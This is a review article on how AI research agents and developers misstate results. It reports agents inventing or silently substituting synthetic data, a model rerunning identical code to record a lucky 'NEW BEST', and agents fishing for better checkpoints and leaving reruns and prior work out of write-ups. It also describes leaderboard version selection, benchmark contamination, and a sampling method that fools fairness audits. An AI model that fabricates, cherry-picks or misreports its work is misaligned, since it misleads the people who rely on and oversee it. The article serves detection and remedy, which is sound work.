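Nobody asked the agents in these studies to invent results. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the invented results: pressure to finish, tasks beyond the agent's skill, and training that rewards reports that look complete.

The evidence is strongest for pressure, because *SciIntegrity-Bench* tested it directly. Its standard instructions forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. The researchers repeated the missing-data scenarios without these instructions, running each of the 21 model-scenario combinations three times under each condition.

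| Outcome | With pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the report with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Agent did so without disclosing it | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Pressure made agents much more likely to hide the substitution but barely changed how often they made it. Even when agents disclosed a problem, they often mentioned it in a section on limitations and left the main findings and recommendations unchanged, so anyone who read only the findings would still be misled. The experiment was small, and its instructions were unusually forceful, so milder ones might have less effect.

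Lack of time can't be the main cause. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted agents up to five times to improve unfinished work, yet most submissions still failed. An agent's longer runs also didn't produce more honest papers than its shorter ones.

Lack of skill clearly plays a part. Chen and colleagues read the logs in *MLR-Bench* and found that invented results often followed a failure, such as a program crashing or software being unavailable. FabScore's results also fit this explanation. The AI Scientist, which started from working code and fixed datasets, had a much lower share of fabricated claims than MLR-Agent, which had to build its experiments from scratch. The two systems also used different models and worked on different problems, so this comparison is only suggestive.

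An agent that lacks the skill to run an experiment could say so, so lack of skill doesn't explain why its report describes the experiment as done. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 met similar shares of the scientific requirements (75% and 71%) but differed far more on the integrity requirements (89% and 67%).

Sometimes the agent recognised the problem but didn't address it. In one *SciIntegrity-Bench* scenario, a retailer set its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so higher sales led to more advertising as well as the reverse. Google's Gemini noted a method that might account for this, but used a simpler analysis and claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

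Training could explain why agents tend to finish tasks rather than refuse them. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, and *SciIntegrity-Bench* argues that this rewards continuing over refusing. *MLR-Bench* proposes a similar explanation because Claude Code kept inventing results even when instructed not to. The 56% of runs that used synthetic data without any pressure also fit this explanation. But they fit equally well with the idea that language models, because they generate plausible text, may fill in missing data whatever the later training rewarded. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in that training, which none of these studies did.

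Careless checking can produce false reports without any intent to deceive, and it deserves more attention than it gets in this debate. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that the agent had accepted weak evidence of its own success in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then checked for completion against the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

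If careless checking is a major cause, a separate check should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test called EviBound in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none passed verification. The gap closed only when the system required evidence before accepting a claim. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) followed agents through two research projects in which the lead agent was told to double-check its helpers' work. It caught all five of the helpers' misstated results. The human reviewers found no misrepresented experiments or data in either final paper, and the agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to give a rate, but they show that false reporting isn't inevitable.

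### Do newer systems do better?

The best recent systems misstate their work less often, though the improvement is uneven. *Into the Unknown* offers the fairest comparison because it gave every agent the same 15 problems and the same judge.

| Agent | Papers that met every integrity requirement | Share of integrity requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% |
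| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 | 0 of 45 | 54–65% |

OpenAI's newer model did better than its older one, and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 5. With 15 papers per model, the counts in the middle column could partly reflect luck, but the right-hand column is based on many more judgements and shows the same improvement. But Opus 5 met fewer of the integrity requirements than Opus 4.8, even though it met more of the scientific requirements (67% against 60%), so a more capable model can write less reliable reports.

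FARS, the newest system in the FabScore study, had by far the lowest fabrication rate. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system's design limits what an agent can misreport. One agent turns each research proposal into a fixed list of experiments, and the harness assigns them one at a time. A separate review agent must approve the plan for each experiment before it runs. Afterwards, the harness checks that the required output exists instead of relying only on the agent's account. A negative result can still become a paper, so there is less incentive to invent a success.

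It's hard to know how much of the low rate comes from this design. Chen and colleagues suggest that more advanced models may also have helped, and FARS chooses its own projects, which must fit a fixed computing budget. Three of the 30 FARS papers checked contained a fabrication, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. Volunteers who wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers also reported recurring integrity problems, and comparing the papers' numbers with code wouldn't necessarily detect all of these.

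## Can a report mislead when every number in it is real?

A reported number can match the code and the logs exactly and still mislead. With selective reporting, for example, a report gives only the best score from several runs. Anyone who checks that score against the logs will find it there, but the match gives no information about the other runs. Readers who know how many runs there were can easily calculate the size of the exaggeration and correct for it.

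### How much the best run exaggerates

Suppose a model's true score on a benchmark, its average over very many runs, is 60%. Scores from single runs follow a bell curve around this average with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 58% and 62%.

Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that one run scores less than *x* standard deviations above the average. The probability that ten independent runs all score below that level is Φ(*x*)^10. The best of ten beats that level half the time when Φ(*x*) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, so *x* is 1.5. For 100 runs, Φ(*x*) is 0.993 and *x* is about 2.5. The best run's average lead is very close to these values of *x*.

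| Runs | Average lead of the best run | Average best score if the true score is 60% and σ is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 61.1% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 63.1% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 65.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 66.5% |

A better model with a true score of 62%, tested once, would lose to the best of ten runs about two times in three.

A standard deviation (σ) of 2 points between repeat runs is realistic. If a model has the same 60% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, σ is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. With 100 tasks, σ is 4.9 points, and the best score from ten runs would average 67.5%. Real models solve some tasks every time and others never, so their scores vary less between runs than this formula implies.

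Averaging the runs reduces the error instead. The standard error of an average of *N* runs is σ/√*N*, or 0.2 points for 100 runs in the example, so the average will usually be within about 0.4 points of the true score. Reporting only the best of those 100 runs would exaggerate the score by about 5 points.

Reporting the best attempt is reasonable when the user can also identify the best attempt. For example, a programmer who asks for ten programs and can test which one works gets the best of the ten. Timing one program ten times doesn't give the user a better program to choose, because the program is the same each time. A developer who wanted a model to look harmless could instead report the worst of ten runs, which would average 56.9%.

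### Agents that rerun until they get lucky

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model recording a real but misleading timing. A user had asked it to make some code run faster. Anthropic reports that, after finishing the optimisation, the model reran identical code in about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". In its notes, the model gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds and described one result as "same code, lucky measurement". It still recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

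That record is 1.4% faster than the median. Anthropic describes it as an outlier of roughly 2σ, so σ is about 0.05 microseconds. If the timings followed a bell curve, the fastest of 160 would on average be 2.7σ below the median, at about 7.44 microseconds. The record was therefore no better than chance would produce from that many attempts.

The notes disclosed the luck, so the main risk is that someone who sees only the record will be misled. Anthropic cited the episode as one of several failures supporting its view that the model could not replace its researchers. Claude searched internal reports for such examples, and people vetted them. The episode shows that a strong model can behave this way, but not how often it does.

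The same habit affected finished write-ups in a test that the research organisation Epoch AI published in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper it has never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

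Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain if we count only the legitimate part of its method and compare scores after similar running times. On a generous reading it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The models' own write-ups suggested more success. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

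Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Owen and Bye can't tell whether the reruns reflect deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

A check like FabScore could pass such a write-up. The evidence of selection was in the list of training runs and in the models' reasoning. Newer models left out other information. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but its write-up did not mention the technique. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper.

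### Llama 4 and its unreleased versions

A developer can also select among models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

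Meta had customised the experimental version of Maverick to appeal to human voters, and the version people could download was different. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on the leaderboard, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several models that had been available for some time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, ranked above it.

ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, said it was "simply not true" that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. That would have been contamination, which is a different accusation, and denying it doesn't explain why the leaderboard version differed from the released one. On that point Meta said only that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats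 on Llama 4 benchmark* adds in Meta's defence that the leaderboard's rules did not forbid customised models and that the name included the word "Experimental". But readers couldn't tell from that label that the score belonged to a model they couldn't download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), the leaderboard's organisers said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their policies.

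In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had little to do with the project, so his account may be second-hand, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores in particular areas.

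Suppose one version of a model scores 80% on conversation and 60% on coding, while another scores 65% and 75%. A table that lists only the better score in each category would show 80% and 75%, which are both real scores, but neither version achieved both.

Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before the launch, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had tested 10, and academic laboratories had tested none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

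One of Cohere's models, entered twice under different names to measure the effect of luck, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The margins of error on the identical entries were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would gain about twice that, or a little over 20 points. Singh and colleagues simulated larger gains, but they report roughly 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 versions in another. These figures imply very different spreads between versions, about 65 and 27 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from the leaderboard's side, objects that the assumed spread determines the whole result. In its own simulation, even 50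 identical entries produced about a tenth of the claimed gain.

The two sides may be measuring different things. Suppose the versions' true quality has standard deviation τ and voting adds noise with standard deviation σ. Measured scores then have a standard deviation of *s* = √(τ² + σ²). The best measured score leads the average by a multiple of *s*, but only a share σ²/*s*² of that lead is luck. If τ is 25 points and σ is 11, the best of 20 versions leads by about 51 points, of which about 8 are luck and 43 reflect voters' real preference for that version. The total lead is close to the 50-point simulation, and the 8 points fit the claim that luck alone has a much smaller effect.

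Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes would eventually remove the 8 points of luck, although a score that pooled 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones would still include 4 of them. Fresh votes would not remove the 43-point lead, which a developer that could try only one version would not have had on average.

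Arena also said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This answer disappointed Willison, because a developer could still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. Choosing the version people prefer is a normal part of making a product, but the score becomes misleading when readers take it as evidence of general ability, because voters' preferences on one website reflect only part of that ability.

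Private testing gives developers training data as well as scores, because they can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning (further training on examples) from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made to resemble the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They saw little benefit on other tasks.

### Choosing the test setup

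Even with a single model, an evaluator has many ways to run the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences in setup and in how evaluators access a model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the size of the differences that Epoch found:

| What changed | Benchmark | Effect on one model's score |
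|---|---|---|
| Prompts and settings | GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 74% to 80% |
| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5, up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA Diamond | About 80% to below 40% for GLM-4.6 |

One of the settings was temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses when choosing words. Popular testing libraries set it to 0, 0.5 or 1 by default. The differences between hosting companies mostly came from faults, such as cut-off answers, limits on the number of requests and settings that never reached the model. These faults tend to lower scores, and Epoch found more of them with newer models. Tests run just after a release, when public interest is highest, may therefore understate what the model can do.

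Unlike a lucky run, a better harness can produce a real gain if users get the same harness. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a large gain of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must learn unfamiliar games, in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks with the official harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between steps and summarise old material when its context filled up. OpenAI already used both settings in its own products.

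But the higher score was not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* points out, Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in the official harness, which deliberately withholds such aids. Opus 5 would probably also do better in Anthropic's own harness. (The Decoder gives Sol's official score as 7.8%, not 13.3%, possibly because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.) OpenAI's score is therefore poor evidence that Sol is the better model, though it is good evidence of what OpenAI's product can do.

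Developers often put such scores side by side in launch announcements. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that four companies published in the same week of September 2026. A company could run a fresh test of its new model in a carefully tuned setup, but it often took its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or other companies' announcements. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same models. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, but a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic's table and Sol's from Meta's could conclude that Sol was nearly 20 points better.

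### Ordinary variation or manipulation?

An independent rerun can separate noise from a systematic gap. Epoch AI applies this approach to GPQA Diamond by comparing the scores that developers report with the results of its own standardised runs. Let *R* be the reported score, *E* the independent one, and σ_R and σ_E their standard errors. The size of the gap, measured in standard errors, is

(*R* − *E*) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

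If a developer reports 80%, a rerun gives 77% and both standard errors are 2 points, the gap is about 1.1 times its standard error. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, nearly 30% of the time. But if the developer's scores exceed the reruns by an average of 3 points across ten benchmarks with the same standard errors, the standard error of that average is only 0.9 points. The average gap is then 3.4 times its standard error, and luck alone would produce one at least that large less than once in a thousand times.

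A consistent gap between a developer's score and independent scores doesn't prove dishonesty. The developer may have used a better harness, or the independent evaluator may have used a faulty hosting service. The next step is to repeat the test with the developer's settings. If the gap closes, the setup explains it, and the remaining questions are whether the developer disclosed that setup, whether customers can use it, and whether rival models got equal treatment. OpenAI disclosed the setup behind its ARC-AGI-3 result, and customers can use it, but rival models didn't get equal treatment.

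If the gap remains, the developer may have picked its best runs or tested a different model. Llama 4 is the clearest case, since voters on the same leaderboard ranked the downloadable model much lower. Scores alone can't show intent, so evidence of it has to come from records or people, as with Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints.

### Remedies for selection

The most direct remedy is for the evaluator to write down, before seeing any results, the model version, the harness, the number of runs, which score to report and the rule for leaving out failed runs. Mythos Preview was not held to a set number of runs when it wrote "Let me run once more to try for a new record". Stopping only when the result is pleasing biases the reported score upward.

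The rule for counting failed runs can change a model's score. The Decoder notes that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of technical difficulties. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the rest. Evaluators can write a plan that sets the rule before they know which choice would help the score, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they tried the test first and wrote the plan afterwards.

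Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The top score among three equally good versions is 0.85σ too high on average, compared with 2σ among 27, so the limit would cut the exaggeration by more than half. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the rest. Neither rule would stop a company from paying its own panel of voters to choose which version to enter.

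It also helps to choose the winner from one set of runs and measure it with another, so that the luck that helped it win does not affect its score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, an analysis of models competing to train an image classifier as fast as possible, does this by running each submitted solution 200 times to get its score, which reduces the standard error to about a fourteenth of σ. Remeasuring Mythos Preview's record this way would have returned it to about 7.58 microseconds.

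Confidence intervals help only if they account for the selection. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96σ on each side of a single score. If the score is the best of ten equally good runs, the interval contains the true value only when none of the ten was more than 1.96σ too high, which has a probability of 0.975^10, or 78%. For the best of 100 runs, the probability is 8%. To keep the chance that the whole interval lies above the true score at 2.5%, the interval must extend about 2.8σ below the best of ten runs and 3.5σ below the best of 100.

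An uncertainty range can leave out some of the effects of benchmark selection. Anthropic recalculated its combined index of benchmark results 100 times, each time with a random 80% of its benchmarks, and published the resulting ranges. Mythos Preview's range was wide because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely. These ranges show only how much the result depends on particular benchmarks within Anthropic's collection. They don't account for the company's choice of which benchmarks to track, which it acknowledges also has a selection effect.

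## How can the choice or origin of test data mislead?

Anthropic's choice of benchmarks for its index is part of a wider problem, which is that a score depends on which tasks are in the test and where they came from. An evaluator may leave out some tasks, the model's training data may include others, or another model may have written the tasks. Any of these can shift a score, even if the evaluator tests a single version of the model once and reports the result exactly.

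### Leaving tasks out

A model that solves 300 of 500 tasks scores 60%. If the evaluator drops 23 of the tasks the model failed, its score rises to 300/477, or 62.9%. Dropping 23 solved tasks instead would lower it to 277/477, or 58.1%. If a model solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, removing *k* failures raises its score by *pk*/(*N* − *k*). Stronger models therefore gain more. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks would rise from 80% to 83.9%.

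When OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini, it left out the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would not run on its infrastructure. This is not evidence of intent to mislead. The company used the same 477 tasks for all its runs, and other evaluators had similar trouble. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Epoch uses 484.

Leaving out a few test tasks usually has a tiny effect on a model's score. Epoch calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that fails all 16 and solves everything else, but 11 of the 16 have been solved by at least one model on that leaderboard. Leaving out tasks is more worrying when the evaluator doesn't list them, because nobody else can then try them.

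### Samples that only look representative

Crude selection changes the mix of tasks, so an auditor can notice it. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows how to avoid detection in fairness audits, where a company publishes a sample of its decisions as evidence that it treats two groups equally. The method picks a sample that has equal approval rates for both groups but otherwise resembles the full data as closely as possible.

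One test uses an invented lender whose applicants have incomes spread evenly from 0 to 1. The lender approves people in group A with incomes above 0.3 and people in group B with incomes above 0.5, so it approves 70% of A and 50% of B. To look fair, it can publish a sample in which 60% of each group was approved. For every 100 people from group A, it replaces ten approved applicants with incomes just above 0.3 with ten rejected ones with incomes just below. For every 100 from group B, it replaces ten rejected applicants just below 0.5 with ten approved ones just above. These swaps hardly change the incomes in the sample. The algorithm looks for the selection that minimises the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another.

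The auditor in this test had 200 independent records of applicants' groups and incomes. A standard statistical comparison of these records with the published sample flagged the sample about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. The method also worked on real records from COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending.

The auditor failed because the independent records did not include the lender's decisions. With decisions for a random sample of applicants, it could have compared the approval rates directly.

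The same trick would work for a capability test. Suppose a model solves 1,000 of a developer's 2,000 private tasks. The developer publishes 500 tasks that match the full set's mix of topics and lengths, but 350 of them are tasks the model solved. The published score is 70%, while the score on the full set is 50%. Comparing topics and lengths would not reveal the selection. If an auditor ran 100 of the unpublished tasks, chosen at random, the model would solve only about 43 on average.

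Checking a sample against the full data makes this kind of manipulation harder, but not always impossible. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) applied seven statistical tests to manipulated samples from seven datasets. They measured fairness by dividing the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions by the higher. Regulators often want this ratio to be at least 0.8.

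| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, sample of 10% | Best undetected, sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Larger samples left less room for manipulation. The fraud data were easier to manipulate because only about 1% of cases were positive, so changing a few was enough. An overseer with access to every decision can calculate the true ratio, so these tests matter most when the overseer checks only whether the sample looks representative. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to ask for large samples, combine several tests and not let the company choose the sample.

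Even when the auditor chooses the sample, a company that can see which items were picked could change its answers to those alone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes hiding these items in a larger pool, so that the company would have to alter answers across the whole pool. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that the auditor also needs an independent idea of what honest answers would look like, for example from its own labelled data.

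### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can raise a score even if the sample of tasks is perfectly fair. Let *c* be the share of test tasks that a model saw in training, with their answers, and let *p* be the share of tasks it would solve without that help. If it solves every task it has seen, its score is

*c* × 1 + (1 − *c*) × *p* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

With *c* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.6, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so a model with a true score of 60% appears to score 68%. The gain is *c*(1 − *p*), which is larger for weaker models. A model with a true score of 30% would reach 44%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 30 points to 24.

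The formula gives an upper limit, because a model doesn't always learn what it has seen. In a separate experiment, *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much models do learn, using 2,048 newly generated programming tasks with four possible answers each. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that a model could not work out. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, training each copy on the facts for a different half of the tasks. For every task, one copy had therefore seen the answer and the other had not.

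Model copies that had not seen the answers scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Copies that had seen them scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher, depending on the model and programming language. Perfect recall would have added 75 points, and each training record appeared 32 times. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gains, so paraphrasing an old benchmark may not remove the effect of contamination.

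The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Singh applied the fine-tuning at less than half strength. Deliberate contamination in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (2025) raised scores by between 2 and 79 percentage points. So we can't work out how much to subtract from a model's score just from knowing that it saw the benchmark.

Developers can also increase contamination by accident. They often filter web pages with a program that picks out high-quality text, and test questions tend to look like high-quality text. If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, that question becomes about 1/0.05 = 20 times as common in the training data. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, found that one existing filter could have this effect, but the project's own filter did not noticeably favour test questions.

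### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could only have memorized. All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix, including its line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

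GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some of them, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The results show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not what share each had seen, so we can't estimate *c*.

OpenAI also asked engineers to examine 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the scoring program required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. This lowers the score of a model that solves the problem in another way, but a model that was trained on the task may reproduce the missing detail.

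If all 82 tasks were impossible without such knowledge, the highest score without it would be 418/500, or 83.6%. Yet the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard from Vals AI, an evaluation company, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September 2026, which means it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. This does not prove contamination, because the model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, some tasks may have been fixable after all, or the model may have looked up answers during the test, which is a separate problem. Whatever the explanation, a rise from 84% to 97% is weak evidence of better programming.

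### Ways to detect contamination

Some methods require the benchmark's creators to prepare in advance, for example by adding a canary string, a unique marker that shouldn't appear anywhere else. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove the files that contain it, and a model that reproduces the marker has probably been trained on those files. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that a developer who wants to cheat can ignore the marker.

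A model may also reproduce the marker with errors, so *AgentFairBench* (2026) looks for near matches to its 28-character marker. To measure similarity, it counts the single-character edits between two strings, divides by the length of the longer one and subtracts the result from 1. One wrong character gives a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 96%. The marker appears in the public files and on every private question. If a model can reproduce it and the model's developer had no access to the public files, that suggests the private questions have leaked.

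A subtler marker is a watermark, added by having a language model reword the questions while slightly favouring words chosen by a secret key. Training on the reworded questions leaves a statistical trace of that preference in the trained model. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) found that Llama 3 models scored about the same on reworded science questions as on the originals, so the watermark did not spoil the test.

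Other methods work on existing benchmarks. An order test compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in random orders, for example 99 of them. If the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to have the highest probability, so the published order will rank first only 1% of the time. Memorisation tests check whether a model can complete a question from its opening words, or whether it assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording.

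Contamination detectors have done poorly in realistic conditions. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated. They scored each detector by how often it rated a question the model had seen as more suspicious than one it hadn't, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 89% at first, but only 80% after the model was briefly trained further on clean data, even though the model still scored about 7 points too high on the benchmarks. When they contaminated finished reasoning models instead, one model's average score rose from 48% to 60%, while almost all the detectors did little better than guessing.

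Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, later tested three detectors on 25 models whose training data were also known. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 checks (60%). The 32 simplest checks, which used text collections cut down to the size of a benchmark, show how the detectors differ.

| Detector | What it looks for | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | More familiarity with the test than with similar unseen text | 28 of 32 |
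| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, but a model writes the comparison text | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Whether showing the model another item from the test lowers its confidence | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged everything, so it was right half the time. LLM Dataset Inference did well here, but in later checks it raised false alarms when the comparison text differed in style from the benchmark. Auditors rarely have comparison text that is both similar and certainly unseen. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still more reliable than any of the three detectors. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a negative result doesn't last, because the next model may train on the benchmark.

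Fresh questions avoid much of this difficulty. Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add questions that existing models cannot have seen. They can also help to estimate past contamination. If a model scores *S* on an old test and *p* on an equally hard new one, rearranging the earlier formula gives

*c* = (*S* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

Scores of 68% on the old test and 60% on the new one imply that the model had seen 20% of the old questions, or more if it got some of those wrong. This estimate assumes that the two tests are equally hard, and with 500 questions in each, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 3 points.

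Keeping test questions private also protects them, but then outsiders can't check whether the owner chose them fairly. An independent body that people trusted could address both problems by holding the questions and running the tests.

### Tests written by models

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Oxford Internet Institute, found that 31.2% of 445 benchmarks included questions written by language models. Such questions are cheap to produce and can be new, but they may have incorrect answer keys, be too easy, or favour the model that wrote them.

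Errors in a model-written answer key can give a worse model the higher score, and that model is likely to be related to the one that wrote the key. Suppose 10% of the answers in the key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one that shares half of the key's errors and answers all the remaining questions correctly scores 95%.

Removing errors can make a test too easy. If the model that wrote the test answers each question several times and discards those it answers inconsistently, it removes many questions with wrong answers, but also many that it found hard. Every stronger model may then score close to 100%, leaving their scores too similar to distinguish them.

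Evaluators can measure favouritism by having two models write tests and giving both tests to both models. Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Test written by A | Test written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 72% | 74% |

Suppose model A leads model B by 8 points on A's own test and trails by 4 on B's. If each model gets the same advantage from its own test, A's real lead is (8 − 4)/2 = 2 points and the advantage is (8 + 4)/2 = 6 points. Someone who saw only the results from A's test would think A's lead was four times as large as it is.

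Caban cites a study that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular agent benchmarks. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. The study shows that flawed tasks are common, but not whether model-written or human-written tasks are worse, because it doesn't compare the two.

More direct evidence comes from simulated users, whose side of the conversation is also written by a model. Seshadri and colleagues, whose work Caban describes, compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online-shopping tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. On hard tasks, the simulations made agents look less capable than they were, and on moderately difficult tasks, more capable. OpenAI had a similar problem when testing o3, and reported an additional result with GPT-4.1 as the customer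 because GPT-4o was much worse at following the instructions for that role.

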